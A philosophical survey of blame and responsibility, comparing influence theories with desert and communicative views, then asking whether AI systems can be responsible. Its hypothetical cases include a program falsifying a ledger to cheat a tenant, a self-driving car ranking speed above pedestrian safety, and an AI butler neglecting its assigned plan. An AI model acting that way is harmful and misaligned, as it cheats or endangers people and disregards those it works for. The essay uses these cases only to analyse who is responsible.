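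Because Vargas has a separate test for who counts as a responsible agent, he can easily say that Jane is not yet one but that the parent should still scold her, since this is how children become responsible agents. The drawback is that the parent treats Jane as a responsible agent when she isn't one. Vargas thinks that wholehearted blame includes a judgement that its target passes the test, so the parent's indignation ought to be partly for show.

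For McGeer and Pettit, much depends on whether Jane can recognize that her parent expects better of her. If she can, she already has part of the ability that the scolding appeals to, and the parent supplies some of the rest. McGeer has also distinguished levels of reasons-responsiveness, so she doesn't have to classify Jane as simply responsible or not.

Jefferson argues that Jane is partly responsible for kicking Jimmy, and rejects the idea that she is a fitting target of the practice without being responsible. Her parent also holds her partly responsible, with more explanation and milder consequences than an adult would get. If a one-year-old hits someone, the parent just takes the hand away and says no. Jefferson admits that parents often act sterner than they feel, but sees a gradual change from managing a baby to blaming an adult.

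McGeer and Pettit could accept most of this. They seem to differ from Jefferson over whose improvement counts, because they justify scolding Jane mainly by what it does for her. Jefferson also counts the benefits to those who blame and to others in the practice, and so needs a further rule against using one person merely to improve the rest.

Jefferson's description of Jane is the most natural of the three, since few parents think that a child becomes responsible overnight, but it doesn't refute Vargas. Jane might notice Jimmy's pain and hold back in 30 of 100 similar moments, and in 70 of 100 by the time she is ten. Vargas could let blame increase with that number. He would lose the sharp line between agents who are responsible and those who aren't, but he doesn't obviously need one.

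### Whether the newer theory is really new

This view depends on a difference between acting on moral reasons and merely behaving well. Harland (2020), in *Beyond the Moral Influence Theory?*, argues that Vargas's model has no such difference, and is therefore just the old influence theory renamed, with all its defects.

Vargas allows that people can respond to a moral consideration without thinking of it as moral or even being conscious of it. A nagging feeling may be enough. Harland takes this to mean that responding to moral considerations is just a disposition to behave well for reasons other than personal gain.

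Harland imagines Fred, who grows up in a liberal society and says cruel, racist things as a small boy. His parents confiscate his tablet, his teacher sends him to the naughty corner, and other children aren't allowed to play with him. After some years he is disgusted by his own prejudice, but when someone asks why people of other races should be treated equally, he can only say that they just should. John grows up in a religiously conservative society and comes to abhor homosexuality by the same process. Harland calls Fred a "moral drifter" who was lucky in the values he absorbed. Blame has improved Fred's behaviour, perhaps permanently, but it doesn't seem to have made him a better moral agent.

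If Fred's kind of responsiveness is enough, toddlers who hug people in distress may count as responsible agents, and so may rats, which have freed caged companions in experiments. Vargas wanted to exclude both. If he requires more, such as careful scrutiny of one's own convictions, he needs evidence that praise and blame produce it, and Harland finds little such evidence. Harland also asks what would be wrong with a nasty-tasting pill that gave people moral insight, if that is the aim. Vargas can answer by appealing to people's rights, but a defender of the old theory could do the same.

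However, some abilities fall between having a nagging feeling and scrutinising reasons as a philosopher would. Suppose Fred now works at the letting agency and would never insult anyone, but he always shows foreign applicants the worst flats. A colleague points this out. If Fred can see that this wrongs people in the same way as the insults did, he is responding to a reason and not just avoiding a list of forbidden words. A rat can't do that, and a toddler barely can. Blame might plausibly teach this ability, since people who reproach someone usually mention what the person overlooked.

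This reply relies on McGeer and Pettit's idea of an audience, but John was extremely sensitive to his audience, and it made him worse. So a defender needs some independent standard for which audiences improve a person's moral agency. Jefferson accepts this sort of dependence, because a theory of responsibility is supposed to explain how to respond to wrong acts, not which acts are wrong. That seems fair. But it means that a practice of blame can produce obedient, sincere and badly mistaken people, and we can use an agency-cultivation view to condemn that practice only if we already know that they are mistaken.

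Vargas has since described the benefits of the practice more broadly. In *Constitutive Instrumentalism and the Fragility of Responsibility* (2021), he argues that the practice is justified because social creatures need it to secure the goods of a shared, cooperative life. It does this partly by disposing them to follow norms, and partly through costly signals about who is suitable to cooperate with, which are believable because sending them requires some sacrifice. This makes it easier to see why people would want such a practice. But the broader account doesn't do much to answer Harland, because a drifter like Fred follows norms very well.

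Harland also objects to Vargas's test of similar situations. To decide whether a rowdy boy is responsible for disrupting her class, a schoolteacher using the test has to ask whether he would have behaved well in a suitable proportion of similar situations. To set that proportion, she has to work out whether blaming boys like him generally does good. Harland argues that once she knows it does, she can blame him without the test. The test also seems to reverse the usual order of explanation. People ordinarily think that someone is blameworthy because he was free to do otherwise, but under the test the boy counts as free because it is useful to blame boys like him.

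Vargas can concede that the test is hard to use. In *What's the Relationship Between the Theory and Practice of Moral Responsibility?*, Argetsinger and Vargas (2022) argue that one theory can't easily both explain the foundations of responsibility and guide people in real situations. A theory of what makes the boy responsible need not also give his teacher a way to check whether he is. She can go by rough signs, such as whether he quietens down when the head teacher walks past.

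The objection that the test is redundant is weaker than it looks. The distance at which drivers must be able to read a number plate is set for the sake of road safety, but finding out whether a particular driver can do so requires checking her eyesight, not accident statistics. Similarly, the benefits of blaming rowdy boys could determine the standard a boy must meet, but the teacher would still have to find out whether this boy meets it. He might be partly deaf, for example. Harland would presumably say that the teacher need only ask which class of boys he belongs to. But she needs some way of sorting them, and it is sensible to ask what he would have done if things had been slightly different.

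The objection that this view gets things backwards is harder to answer. "Fit to drive" means fit by a standard that people chose for their own purposes, and few people think of free will that way. Vargas can accept this because he is openly a revisionist and expects to give up part of the ordinary idea of responsibility, but he seems to be giving up more than he says.

This view poses the biggest problem for people who believe in desert. Vargas thinks blame may build moral agency best if people blame one another according to what they deserve, so he would keep desert as a rule within the practice of blame. Harland replies that this isn't what defenders of desert want. On Vargas's model, we would have good reason to stop blaming people according to desert if some other practice produced better moral agents.

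## The view that blame answers what was done, whatever its effects

People who believe in desert want a reason for blaming Ruth that would still hold if blame did no good. When her tenant explains why he resents her, he will talk about the falsified ledger and probably won't mention her future bookkeeping. Philosophers who hold the backward-looking view think his explanation is complete. They disagree about whether it is about desert, and about what he wants from Ruth when he tells her.

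### Strawson's argument about efficacy

Strawson presented the dispute as one between an optimist, who thinks blame can survive determinism because it works, and a pessimist, who thinks it can't. The pessimist grants that people often act without compulsion or insanity, but asks why that sort of freedom should justify blame. He complains that efficacy is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as we understand it.

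Strawson thinks this complaint is justified, and he tries to explain it without the pessimist's further claim that responsibility requires determinism to be false. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, indignation, guilt and similar feelings "reactive attitudes", and they respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. They also rest on a demand for some regard from others, and Strawson thinks making this demand is simply being prone to such feelings when someone ignores it.

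A manager who made no such demand could still deal with Colin by working out which threats and rewards affect him. Strawson calls this the objective attitude: seeing someone as a thing to manage, treat or train. He accepts that we sometimes take this attitude even towards normal adults, for reasons of policy or to rest from the strain of involvement. He objects that the optimist's account includes only policy, treatment and control. A tenant who thought only in those terms could want Ruth to stop cheating, but he couldn't resent her for having cheated.

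Strawson says it is far from wrong to stress that blame regulates behaviour, and that we may have good reason to drop or change a practice if it doesn't work as we thought. But he adds that we can't understand how blame works unless we remember that it expresses what people feel. This is plausible. Ruth is ashamed partly because her tenant's anger shows her how he regards what she did. If she found out that he felt nothing and had read in a handbook that anger reduces repeat offences, she would probably be much less ashamed.

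So blame may work best when people aren't thinking about its effects, as Jefferson also allows. But then an influence theorist must explain which reasons people should think about instead.

McGeer (2014) goes further and reads Strawson himself as an avowed consequentialist. Strawson does say that if we could choose whether to have reactive attitudes at all, we could choose rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life, but he thinks we have no such choice. He compares these attitudes to our habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. We can correct particular inferences, but we can't decide whether to keep the habit. This argument doesn't make a tenant's resentment depend on whether it will improve Ruth.

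According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics doubt that people are so deeply committed to these attitudes. Even if they are, that doesn't make the attitudes correct, just as some people's inability to stop fearing harmless spiders doesn't make the spiders dangerous. The backward-looking side therefore also has to show that resentment can be correct.

### Why influence and responsibility fit badly

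According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace objects that an account like Smart's leaves out part of blame, an attitude focused on the past wrong. For Smart, blaming Ruth means giving her conduct a bad grade and thinking that a suitable motive would have changed it. An auditor could make both judgements without minding what she did.

In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) briefly raises two difficulties for what he calls the influenceability theory. One is that the theory seems to confuse the question of whether a moral judgement applies to someone with the question of whether to express it to them.

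The second difficulty is about timing. Suppose someone drugs lorry driver B's tea, and B drives off in a daze without checking his brakes. No threat or appeal could have influenced him then, but by Monday he is sober and would respond to reproach. If the purpose of blame is to influence conduct, his state on Monday is what matters, because only a conversation held then can affect what he does next. Yet we ordinarily judge responsibility by the person's state at the time of the act, which gives B a good excuse. Smart's test also applies to the time of the act, so it gives the right answer about B, but it is hard to see why someone interested only in future conduct would choose that test.

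Scanlon also argues that influenceability can never fit responsibility well, because the usefulness of blame depends on too many things besides the act. Counting the effects on other people improves the fit in some cases, he says, but adds even more considerations that seem irrelevant. He acknowledges that some supporters of the theory want to replace the ordinary notion of responsibility; a poor fit is not much of an objection to them.

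George Sher's objection applies to reformers too. In a 2006 passage that Klampfer quotes, Sher imagines people who see wrongdoing only as a problem about the future, and finds them profoundly strange. He says that to most of us, a wrong matters primarily for what it is, not for what it "augurs". In Boston Review, he adds that people condemn a wrong with much the same energy they put into urging themselves and others to act well beforehand. He doubts that anyone could sustain a habit of begging themselves not to do something and then, once they had done it, thinking "oh well, never mind". If he is right, we may have to accept blame as part of being committed to morality.

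This argument supports minding about wrongs more than it supports blaming people. A gardener who cares about her roses will be upset when frost kills them, but she doesn't blame the frost. Sher could reply that a wrong, unlike frost damage, is someone's doing, so it is hard to mind it fully without holding it against that person. That seems true of Ruth's tenant, though some people hate what a friend did without holding it against the friend.

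Like the influence theory, Wallace's own theory explains being responsible in terms of when it is appropriate to hold someone responsible. Angela Smith objects to this approach, and Maher defends it in *On being and holding responsible*. If a man misses his daughter's violin concert, a neighbour who barely knows him may have no business reproaching him, but the man is no less responsible. Maher answers that people with the right standing could still reproach him, and that for some acts, being open to their reproach is part of being responsible. If Maher is right, defining being responsible in terms of holding responsible is not in itself a mistake, and what matters is what makes the reproach appropriate.

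### Whether blame needs desert

*Responsibility: The State of the Question* (Shoemaker 2020) describes three views of what justifies blame that hurts. The most popular is that the wrongdoer deserves it, and that this desert is "basic", meaning it needs no deeper justification. A broadly Kantian version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes, adds that blame recognises the wrongdoer's dignity as a rational agent who chose the deed. The second view bases desert on a moral theory, such as one about the principles people would have agreed to. On the third view, blame needs no moral justification of this kind. It is fitting if it represents the wrongdoer accurately, as fear is fitting if the thing feared is dangerous.

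Whether the third view can do without desert depends on what resentment represents. Gideon Rosen thinks resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. If he is right, resentment of Ruth is accurate only if she deserves to suffer.

Shoemaker replies that the aim of blaming anger is acknowledgement, not pain. He imagines insisting that someone who thinks the Holocaust was no big deal watch a powerful documentary about it. If the film works, the viewer will be horrified, which will hurt, but hurting them was not the aim. He compares this pain to the tyre wear caused by sending someone back to the shop for milk.

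We can test this by supposing that Ruth takes a pill that lets her understand and admit everything she did without discomfort. Some tenants would be satisfied. Others would doubt that she had really taken it in, which fits Shoemaker's view that painful feelings are an essential part of acknowledging a horror. Still others would feel that she had got off lightly, which fits Rosen's view. Resentment probably varies in this respect. Shoemaker admits that angry people sometimes do want pain, but he says this desire is theirs and not part of the anger itself, a claim that seems hard to check.

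People who believe in desert also disagree about how much it matters. Klampfer mentions an analysis on which "Ruth deserves blame" means only that a world where she gets it is intrinsically better than one where she doesn't. Fairly modest improvements in people's conduct could then outweigh desert. Others think desert bears directly on what we ought to do, which gives it much more weight. But even they can let the tenant keep quiet if speaking would only make things worse, because someone can deserve a reproach without anyone having a duty to deliver it.

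### Blame as a message

If blame seeks acknowledgement, it is natural to think of it as a kind of message. Gary Watson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that the reactive attitudes are "incipiently forms of communication". They express a moral demand, and it makes sense to express a demand only to someone who can understand it. This explains why we exempt infants from blame, and the explanation doesn't depend on whether scolding them works.

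Michael McKenna has developed the idea into a theory of moral conversation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Ruth's false entry is the opening move, because it shows how little she cared about the tenant. His reproach is the second move, and her apology or excuse is the third. McKenna thinks that someone with a severe enough moral impairment can't make the opening move, because nothing they do can show regard or disregard for others in this way. Coleen Macnamara thinks blame recognises the moral significance of what someone did and calls on that person to recognise it too, usually by feeling guilt or remorse. She doubts that blame is a demand.

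Wanting acknowledgement is different from wanting better conduct, so these accounts don't reintroduce a forward-looking condition, even though acknowledgement comes after blame. Ruth could sincerely acknowledge what she did and cheat again in a weak moment next month. She could also stop cheating because she is afraid of the police, without acknowledging anything. Acknowledgement may still often lead to better conduct.

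A message can also be fitting when nobody listens. A resident who writes to the council about a dangerous crossing has not made a mistake even if an official throws the letter away unread. Some philosophers, including Pamela Hieronymi and Matthew Talbert, treat blame as a form of moral protest, and people often have good reason to protest to those who ignore them. On this view, the tenant can fittingly reproach Colin while expecting him to shrug. The view applies less clearly to someone whom no message could reach, such as a person who has died.

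Watson's requirement that the person be able to understand is closer to the influence theory. Someone might understand an accusation as well as a lawyer does and yet be unable to care about it. But if grasping a moral demand requires being able to care about it, then communicative accounts require something very like the capacity to respond to blame. They require it for a different reason, though, and McKenna's account requires it at a different time. Ruth must have had the capacity when she falsified the ledger, because otherwise the false entry would not have been a move in the conversation. This requirement leaves open whether the tenant's reproach will improve her.

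One kind of blame depends on its effects. Bernard Williams described "proleptic" blame, in which we blame someone for ignoring a reason he could not yet see, and so help him to see it. According to Shoemaker, Miranda Fricker agrees that the offender's painful acknowledgement resolves blame, but she also draws on Williams and is sympathetic to forward-looking justifications. Bert, the philosopher who always writes "he", might be a suitable target for proleptic blame. Shoemaker worries that this leads towards blaming the innocent. If we may blame Bert to teach him, we might equally blame someone who has done nothing wrong but would learn just as much.

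Bert at least did what we blame him for, so there is an obvious place to stop, but stopping there relies on a fact about the past.

### Whether good effects are the wrong kind of reason

These objections have something in common. Stephen Darwall finds it in Strawson's remark about the right sort of basis and calls it "Strawson's Point", although Miller (2014), in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, denies that it was Strawson's. Philosophers call it the wrong-kind-of-reason objection, and we can set it out in steps:

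1. Some attitudes represent their object as being a certain way. To believe that a bridge is sound is to take it to be sound, and to fear a dog is to see it as dangerous.
2. Such an attitude is fitting only if its object really is that way.
3. A false belief can be useful. A climber who has to cross a rotten bridge may walk more steadily if she believes it is sound. That gives her a reason to get herself to believe it, but it is not evidence that the bridge is sound.
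4. Blame represents someone as having done wrong and, in doing so, having shown too little regard for others.
5. The fact that blame would improve Ruth is not evidence that she did either of these things.
6. So her improvement may be a reason to work up some blame, or to pretend to it, but it can't make the blame fitting.
7. To be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of blame. So the fact that blame would improve Ruth can't be what makes her blameworthy.

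One of Klampfer's several replies to this objection is that nobody has drawn a clear general line between the right and wrong kinds of reason. A common proposal is that the right kind are facts about the object of the attitude and the wrong kind are facts about the attitude itself. But the effect blame would have on Ruth is a fact about both her and the blame.

That proposal seems to fail, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Suppose a dog would calm down if you were afraid of it. This is a fact about the dog as well as about fear, yet it doesn't make the dog dangerous. We can tell that this is the wrong kind of reason to fear the dog, even without a general theory of how the right and wrong kinds differ.

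Klampfer's best reply is to deny step 4 as it stands. He defines blame as a negative appraisal of someone for substandard behaviour that came from a corrigible fault of character, will or motivation, and says that blame aims to improve the behaviour. If blame represents the fault as corrigible, then blaming Ruth is accurate only if she can improve.

However, much actual blame doesn't seem to represent faults in this way. A tenant who has given up hope that Colin will improve still blames him, perhaps more bitterly than before. Even if blame always aimed at improvement, the chance of achieving that aim would not make the blame fitting. People often apologise to be forgiven, but a friend's willingness to forgive you doesn't show that you have anything to apologise for.

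Klampfer also argues that his theory doesn't allow us to blame the innocent, because we can't sincerely blame people unless we believe that they did wrong. He is probably right about sincere blame. But a manager might sincerely and mistakenly believe that an innocent clerk had falsified the books, and the manager's anger might make the clerk more careful. To explain why this blame is unfitting, Klampfer has to appeal to what the clerk did, so openness to influence can be at most an additional condition.

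He is free to propose a new concept of responsibility instead of analysing the old one. But the tenant who resents Ruth would still see her as having wronged him, and redefining "responsible" would not change whether she did.

Jefferson's theory suggests a more promising reply. Because effects justify only the practice of blame as a whole, the tenant's own reason for blaming Ruth can be of the right kind. Similarly, we might defend the practice of believing what the evidence supports as useful, without treating usefulness as evidence for any particular belief.

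Shoemaker objects that views that justify rules about blame by their effects only happen to forbid blaming the innocent. If a practice that allowed it had better effects, these views would favour that practice. An absolute ban would avoid this, but it would be odd for such a view, because it would apply even where breaking it did more good. Jefferson could answer that blaming the innocent would still be inaccurate in the new practice, however useful it was. This answer seems right, but it means that good effects could not make anyone blameworthy and could at most give us a reason to make false accusations.

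The objection also affects Jefferson's definition of a responsible agent as one whose moral agency blame can develop or maintain. Resentment may well represent Ruth as someone who could have done better that afternoon, but not obviously as someone who will go on developing.

The objection is much weaker against acts of blaming, such as docking Ruth's pay or reproaching her aloud, because good effects are an ordinary reason for an action. So someone can accept all seven steps and still think that the tenant should speak only if it will help. But they can't infer from the expected benefit that Ruth is blameworthy.

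### Sceptics who keep some blame

Derk Pereboom agrees with believers in desert about what responsibility in the usual sense requires, but he thinks nobody meets the requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that whether determinism is true or false, we lack the free will that desert requires. He would still keep some ordinary ways of blaming, to protect potential victims, repair relationships and help people form better characters. Gregg Caruso, who has co-written work with Pereboom, takes a similar view.

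Bruce Waller's position is more drastic. As Klampfer describes it, we should abolish the kind of responsibility that justifies praise and blame. Klampfer thinks we would lose something socially useful by doing so.

Pereboom and Schlick would treat Ruth in much the same way. Neither thinks she should suffer merely because she did wrong, and both would have someone talk to her if that would do some good. So far, they differ only over the word "responsible", which Schlick would apply to her and Pereboom, using it in its usual sense, would not.

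Klampfer himself comes close to the sceptics when he suggests that, even if nobody is really responsible, we might keep holding people responsible because doing so has benefits. He supports this with an example from the political philosopher David Miller. A teacher who finds a classroom in a mess may judge that Johnny made the mess, and this judgement is correct or incorrect. She may instead tell him, without knowing who did it, that he is responsible for clearing it up. This can be justified or unjustified, but it can't be incorrect. A sceptic can keep assigning responsibility in this second way and give up judgements of the first kind, at least where they mean that someone deserves blame.

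The two views still differ in substance about resentment. If Rosen is right that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, and the sceptics are right that nobody has basic desert, then all resentment is mistaken, and the sceptics have a reason to want less of it even where it works. Pereboom imagines rational beings without emotions who care about right and wrong and hold one another to account without resentment or guilt. Arneson, by contrast, is willing to keep feelings that rest on a mistake if they do enough good. But if Shoemaker is right about resentment, it may be accurate even though nobody has basic desert, and the sceptics would have less reason to give it up.

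The purposes that sceptics give for blame also go beyond influencing the wrongdoer. Colin's tenant might reproach him in front of a colleague so that the colleague watches the next deposit. On Pereboom's view, that purpose could justify the reproach even if Colin never changed. But it would not affect whether Colin was responsible on Arneson's definition, because the improvement would not come through Colin's own conduct.

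The wrong-kind-of-reason objection directly targets an influence theorist who says that Ruth is blameworthy because blame would improve her. A sceptic avoids the objection by saying only that it may be worth talking to her, not that she is blameworthy. But the sceptic must then tell the tenant that he is wrong to think Ruth deserves his anger, however badly she treated him.

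## The view that a machine able to adjust to blame is responsible

Few people think that software deserves to suffer, so the dispute between the tenant and the sceptics hardly arises when a program falsifies the ledger. We can still ask whether the program is responsible. The functional view holds that it is if it can take in blame and adjust, which is roughly the influence theory of Schlick and Smart applied to machines. Not everyone who thinks machines can be responsible requires this ability. Some ask only whether it is useful to treat a machine as responsible, and others ask whether the machine can follow moral rules.

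### Responsibility as a way of regulating society

In *Responsible computers?* (2006), Stahl argued that people ascribe responsibility in order to bring about a socially desirable state, usually by attaching penalties or rewards to whoever they find responsible. Philosophers normally require a responsible agent to have knowledge, freedom, some power over the outcome and perhaps emotions. For Stahl, as for Schlick, these conditions matter because threats don't work without them.

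Stahl conceded that computers lack most of these features, including fear. He also declined to argue that computers are responsible just because it would be useful if they were, since what ought to be so may not be. He proposed the term "quasi-responsibility" for linking a computer to a result in order to impose sanctions, without asking whether it meets the usual conditions for responsibility. He thought it enough that computers make decisions in a loose sense, as when a red light stops a driver just as a policeman can.

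Stahl's main example is the software that a multinational company uses to plan its business. It models markets and shapes decisions that may put people out of work, but so many people have worked on it that nobody can trace its decisions to particular individuals. The public could blame the system itself, and a court could make it financially liable or forbid its use. Stahl accepted that such sanctions would eventually fall on people, such as shareholders and users, and insisted that quasi-responsibility must not excuse the humans involved.

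This proposal doesn't require the planning software to detect the ban or learn from it. If companies stop using the system because the public is outraged, the sanction has worked. So a machine can be quasi-responsible and still fail the functional view's test. Stahl's idea is really a way of regulating the people around a machine, as the prefix "quasi" more or less indicates.

Dodig Crnkovic and Persson, in *Sharing moral responsibility with robots* (2008), also treat responsibility as a social regulatory mechanism, but they drop the prefix. If a system handles a task intelligently, learns from experience and makes its own decisions, they think we have reason to call it responsible for the task. If the task has moral consequences, this could count as moral responsibility. They add that responsibility comes in degrees and that machines share it with people. The producer, for instance, must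 ensure that the system works properly in reasonably foreseeable circumstances. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü, in *Robots*, similarly hold that a machine's morality depends on its level of agency, autonomy and intelligence.

Being responsible for a task is what we earlier called role responsibility. A nurse who sleeps through a patient's alarm has failed in her role, and we may also blame her. A monitoring program that misses an irregular heartbeat has failed in its role too, but that doesn't settle whether we may blame it. The importance of the task doesn't settle it either, because a smoke alarm's task is just as important. Dodig Crnkovic and Persson could answer that a smoke alarm doesn't learn or decide anything, but they would then need to explain why learning and deciding turn a role into moral responsibility.

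*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, a later paper by Dodig Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2025), describes moral responsibility as a role in a system of people and machines rather than a trait of an individual. The paper is partly a response to machines that act too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise. It describes a design by Basti and Vitiello in which an AI system learns ethical guidelines and uses a formal logic of obligation to assess its decisions. A check like this might have stopped the letting agency's program from changing the ledger, but it doesn't settle whom the tenant should blame if the check fails. If responsibility were only a role, the agency could make its program morally responsible for deposits just by assigning it that role, which seems too easy.

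### Gogoshin's argument from the limits of blame

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, offers a more detailed argument, which follows Strawson in studying responsibility through the ways people actually hold one another responsible. We can set it out in steps:

1. A responsible agent is a fitting target of our practices of praise and blame, so the standard for responsible agency is whatever standard those practices apply.
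2. The practices track only behaviour, because people can't observe one another's reasons for acting.
3. The practices also directly shape only behaviour.
4. So the standard they apply is behavioural. A responsible agent is one that can reliably behave as moral norms require.
5. A robot that reliably followed the moral rules of its surroundings would meet this standard.
6. So such a robot would be a responsible agent.

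In support of step 2, Gogoshin points out that people generally ask for someone's reasons only after something has gone wrong. A man who helps his neighbour because other people are watching therefore gets the same thanks as one who cares about the neighbour. When people are asked for their reasons, their answers are often rationalisations.

Step 3 relies on an example. A man has promised to help a friend move house, but he stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents it. Gogoshin argues that the promise was a reason to go even if the friend never found out, and that the man already knew this. The resentment therefore gives him something unpleasant to avoid next time, and perhaps new duties such as apologising, but it doesn't supply the moral reason he ignored. In Gogoshin's view, people are in effect programming one another to behave well. They may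 even distract one another from moral reasons, because someone who fears embarrassment may think about that instead.

Gogoshin leaves it to others to say whether engineers can build a robot that reliably follows moral rules, but sees self-driving cars as grounds for optimism. On this account, it does not matter that the robot's design makes it behave well, because we can also praise a kind person who is incapable of cruelty.

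The argument doesn't require that blame change the robot. People need to feel the sting of disapproval to become reliable, but a machine might become reliable through programming alone. For example, one delivery robot might never block a wheelchair ramp because its makers built in a rule against it, and complaints have no effect on it. Another might block ramps whenever it starts work in a new district, but stop once residents have complained. The first robot better fits Gogoshin's standard for responsibility, while the second better fits the functional view, provided that it recognises a complaint as a complaint.

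Gogoshin does discuss robots that learn from blame. Engineers could use a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat rewarded actions and avoid penalised ones, so that people's angry reactions would make bad behaviour rarer. On theories like Schlick's or McGeer's, a robot that responded well enough to our practices might count as fully responsible. But Gogoshin's main argument would still apply to a robot that never learned from blame.

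Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them reliably, even though everyone treats these adults as responsible. Under the behavioural standard, it follows that if Colin cheats enough tenants, he stops being responsible for cheating them. Most people would think that a long record of knowing dishonesty makes him worse rather than exempting him from responsibility.

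The inference to step 4 is also doubtful. Even if people can observe only behaviour, they may care about something else. An examiner sees only what candidates write, but she will cancel a candidate's mark if she learns that he copied his answers, because she was using them as evidence of what he knew. Similarly, the neighbour will think less of his helper if he learns that the man only wanted an audience. Gogoshin replies that when people look into motives, it affects how they decide on punishment, not their first reaction. But if the tenant discovers that Ruth changed the ledger because she had misread a bank statement, he will probably stop resenting her altogether, though her behaviour was the same.

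Gogoshin's claim about what blame shapes is harder to dismiss. McGeer and Pettit would say that a reproach usually mentions the reason the wrongdoer ignored. Gogoshin can answer that the wrongdoer then learns from the reason, and the anger merely accompanies it. That may be true, although people often listen because the speaker is angry.

If our practices set the standard, it also matters whether people already extend them to machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people blamed machines and even attributed guilty states of mind to them. In one, people assigned fairly similar blame to a human, a group and a robot run by AI. These results give Gogoshin's method some evidence to draw on, but people also get angry at ordinary objects such as printers, so a Strawsonian needs some way to tell when blame is a mistake.

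Gogoshin has since taken a different approach. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024) assumes that AI systems can't be responsible in the sense that involves basic desert, or in a sense that depends on fitting reactions to an agent's good or ill will. It asks instead whether our practices of blame are worth protecting, and argues that AI doesn't threaten what is really valuable in them.

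### Conditions that a machine might meet

Christian List (2021) thinks a system needs more than good behaviour to be responsible. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* compares AI systems with companies. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap. List thinks holding the company itself responsible would have avoided the gap, and that similar gaps may arise when an AI system causes harm even though its makers, owners and operators were all careful.

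List rejects the objection that building an AI system makes people responsible for whatever it does. He compares the builders to parents, who help to make their children who they are but aren't normally responsible for what their children do as adults. He thinks the people around a machine are responsible only so far as they played a suitable part, such as knowingly operating it, authorising its use or designing it.

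A gap doesn't by itself show that the machine is responsible, since a harm may be greater than anyone's fault. List therefore also sets conditions for responsibility, which Gogoshin summarises. The agent must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them correctly. It must also be able to get the information it needs for these judgements and have enough control to choose between its options. A company might meet the first condition through an ethics committee or a compliance department. List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't meet all these conditions. He doesn't require consciousness for responsibility, although he thinks a system without it lacks a claim to all the protections we give people.

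The letting agency's program had the bank records, and we can suppose it could have left the ledger alone. If it could also judge that cheating the tenant was wrong and act on that judgement, it is responsible under List's conditions. Those conditions concern its abilities when it changed the ledger, so the shutdown a few minutes later is irrelevant. A machine could meet them without ever changing in response to blame.

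Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, applies Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability to machines, which might be responsible in some of these ways but not others. Suppose the program regularly protects the agency's money at the tenants' expense and can explain its reasons for doing so. We might then attribute the false entry to something like its character and ask it to answer for the entry, even if it is incapable of regard for the tenant.

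But such a program would not be accountable, because accountability, as Gogoshin explains it, depends on regard for others. Tigard says in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021) that AI systems are not close enough to us to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility. Tigard locates responsibility mainly in the attitudes and practices of human communities, which can adapt to include artificial agents.

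### What blame can still do when its target is a machine

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask whether it makes sense to blame an AI system. They treat this as a separate question from whether the system is blameworthy. They list the useful things that blame does and consider which of these it could still do when directed at an AI system. They have in mind systems that act on something like beliefs and goals, as toddlers and many animals do.

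Altehenger and Menges set retribution aside because they doubt that hurting the guilty is good in itself, and they think blame probably can't hurt present or near-future AI systems. Whether blame can improve a system's behaviour depends on its design. A supervisor might review complaints and reprogram the system, or the system might learn directly from many examples of blame. Altehenger and Menges point out that machines could even improve more reliably than people, who often resolve to do better and then give in to temptation, or respond to criticism by blaming somebody else.

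The other uses of blame require less of the machine. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians. A pedestrian who angrily condemns the car stands up for himself and shows bystanders what he cares about. People can discuss what was wrong with the car's priorities even if the car can't join in, just as they discuss the crimes of slaveholders who died long ago.

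Blame can also change a relationship. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI butler that is supposed to put the household's staff plan first, but starts neglecting it to look for bargains online. The household stops relying on the butler and orders a new one. Altehenger and Menges count this as blame, drawing on Scanlon's later view that blaming someone means revising one's relationship with them because they have damaged it. This is their least convincing case, because people also stop relying on a car that won't start.

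Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other considerations may outweigh it. They accept, for example, that blaming a car could distract people from the company that designed it. They also argue that we might have good reason to blame a machine that isn't blameworthy. The usual moral objection to blaming those who aren't blameworthy is that it harms them unfairly, but blame doesn't seem to harm a machine.

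This deals with the unfairness of such blame but not its inaccuracy. Someone who condemns the car for holding pedestrians in contempt is mistaken if the car has no attitude towards them, even if the blame does no harm.

Their findings also raise a difficulty for the functional view. Protest and discussion can be useful even if the car can't learn from them. If being responsible meant being a useful target of blame, many machines that can't adjust would be responsible. Defenders of the functional view therefore have to explain why the machine's own adjustment matters more than blame's other benefits.

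### Whether we can rely on penalties to influence a machine

One could accept that responsibility exists to regulate conduct and still deny that machines can be responsible. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) assume, as they think most functionalists do, that the purpose of responsibility is to maintain or improve society, and they conclude that only humans should be held responsible.

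Schmitz and Bryson discuss government offices, where junior staff answer to senior staff and senior staff answer to elected politicians. This works because superiors can reward and penalise the people below them. Officials dislike losing rank, income or liberty, and nobody can just remove these dislikes. Engineers can easily make an AI system respond to incentives, but they can just as easily make it stop. An operator or a hacker could also stop it, perhaps by deleting the memories the response depends on. Schmitz and Bryson also exclude other animals, but because we can't negotiate with them about rules.

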